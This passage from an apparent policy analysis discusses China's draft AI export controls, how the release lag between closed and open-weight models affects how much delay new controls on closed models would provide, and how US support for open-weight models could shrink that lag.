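China's draft controls could make past lags a poor guide to future ones. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, far above the draft's threshold of two trillion. If licences for open-source exports really are automatic, the rules may not slow anything. But some companies have already become more cautious, and Ding and Anderson report that China's economic planning agency is speeding up new safety standards for developers.

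A longer lag would make new controls on closed models more useful. A rule that starts three months after a closed model's release provides two months of delay if the lag is five months, and six months of delay if the lag is nine. The delay triples although the lag less than doubles, because the three months before the rule starts are lost in both cases.

But the lower bound on the threshold would not fall, because people who downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would still have their copies. If a regulator lowered the threshold because Chinese companies had become more cautious, it would restrict closed models weaker than the ones people had already downloaded.

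Even if caution slows Chinese releases, the lag may not grow, because developers elsewhere can publish too. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was to strongly support open-weight models. If American companies publish models that match the closed frontier, the lag could shrink. The forecast should therefore cover every developer able to publish such a model, and officials should revise it when any of them changes its release policy.
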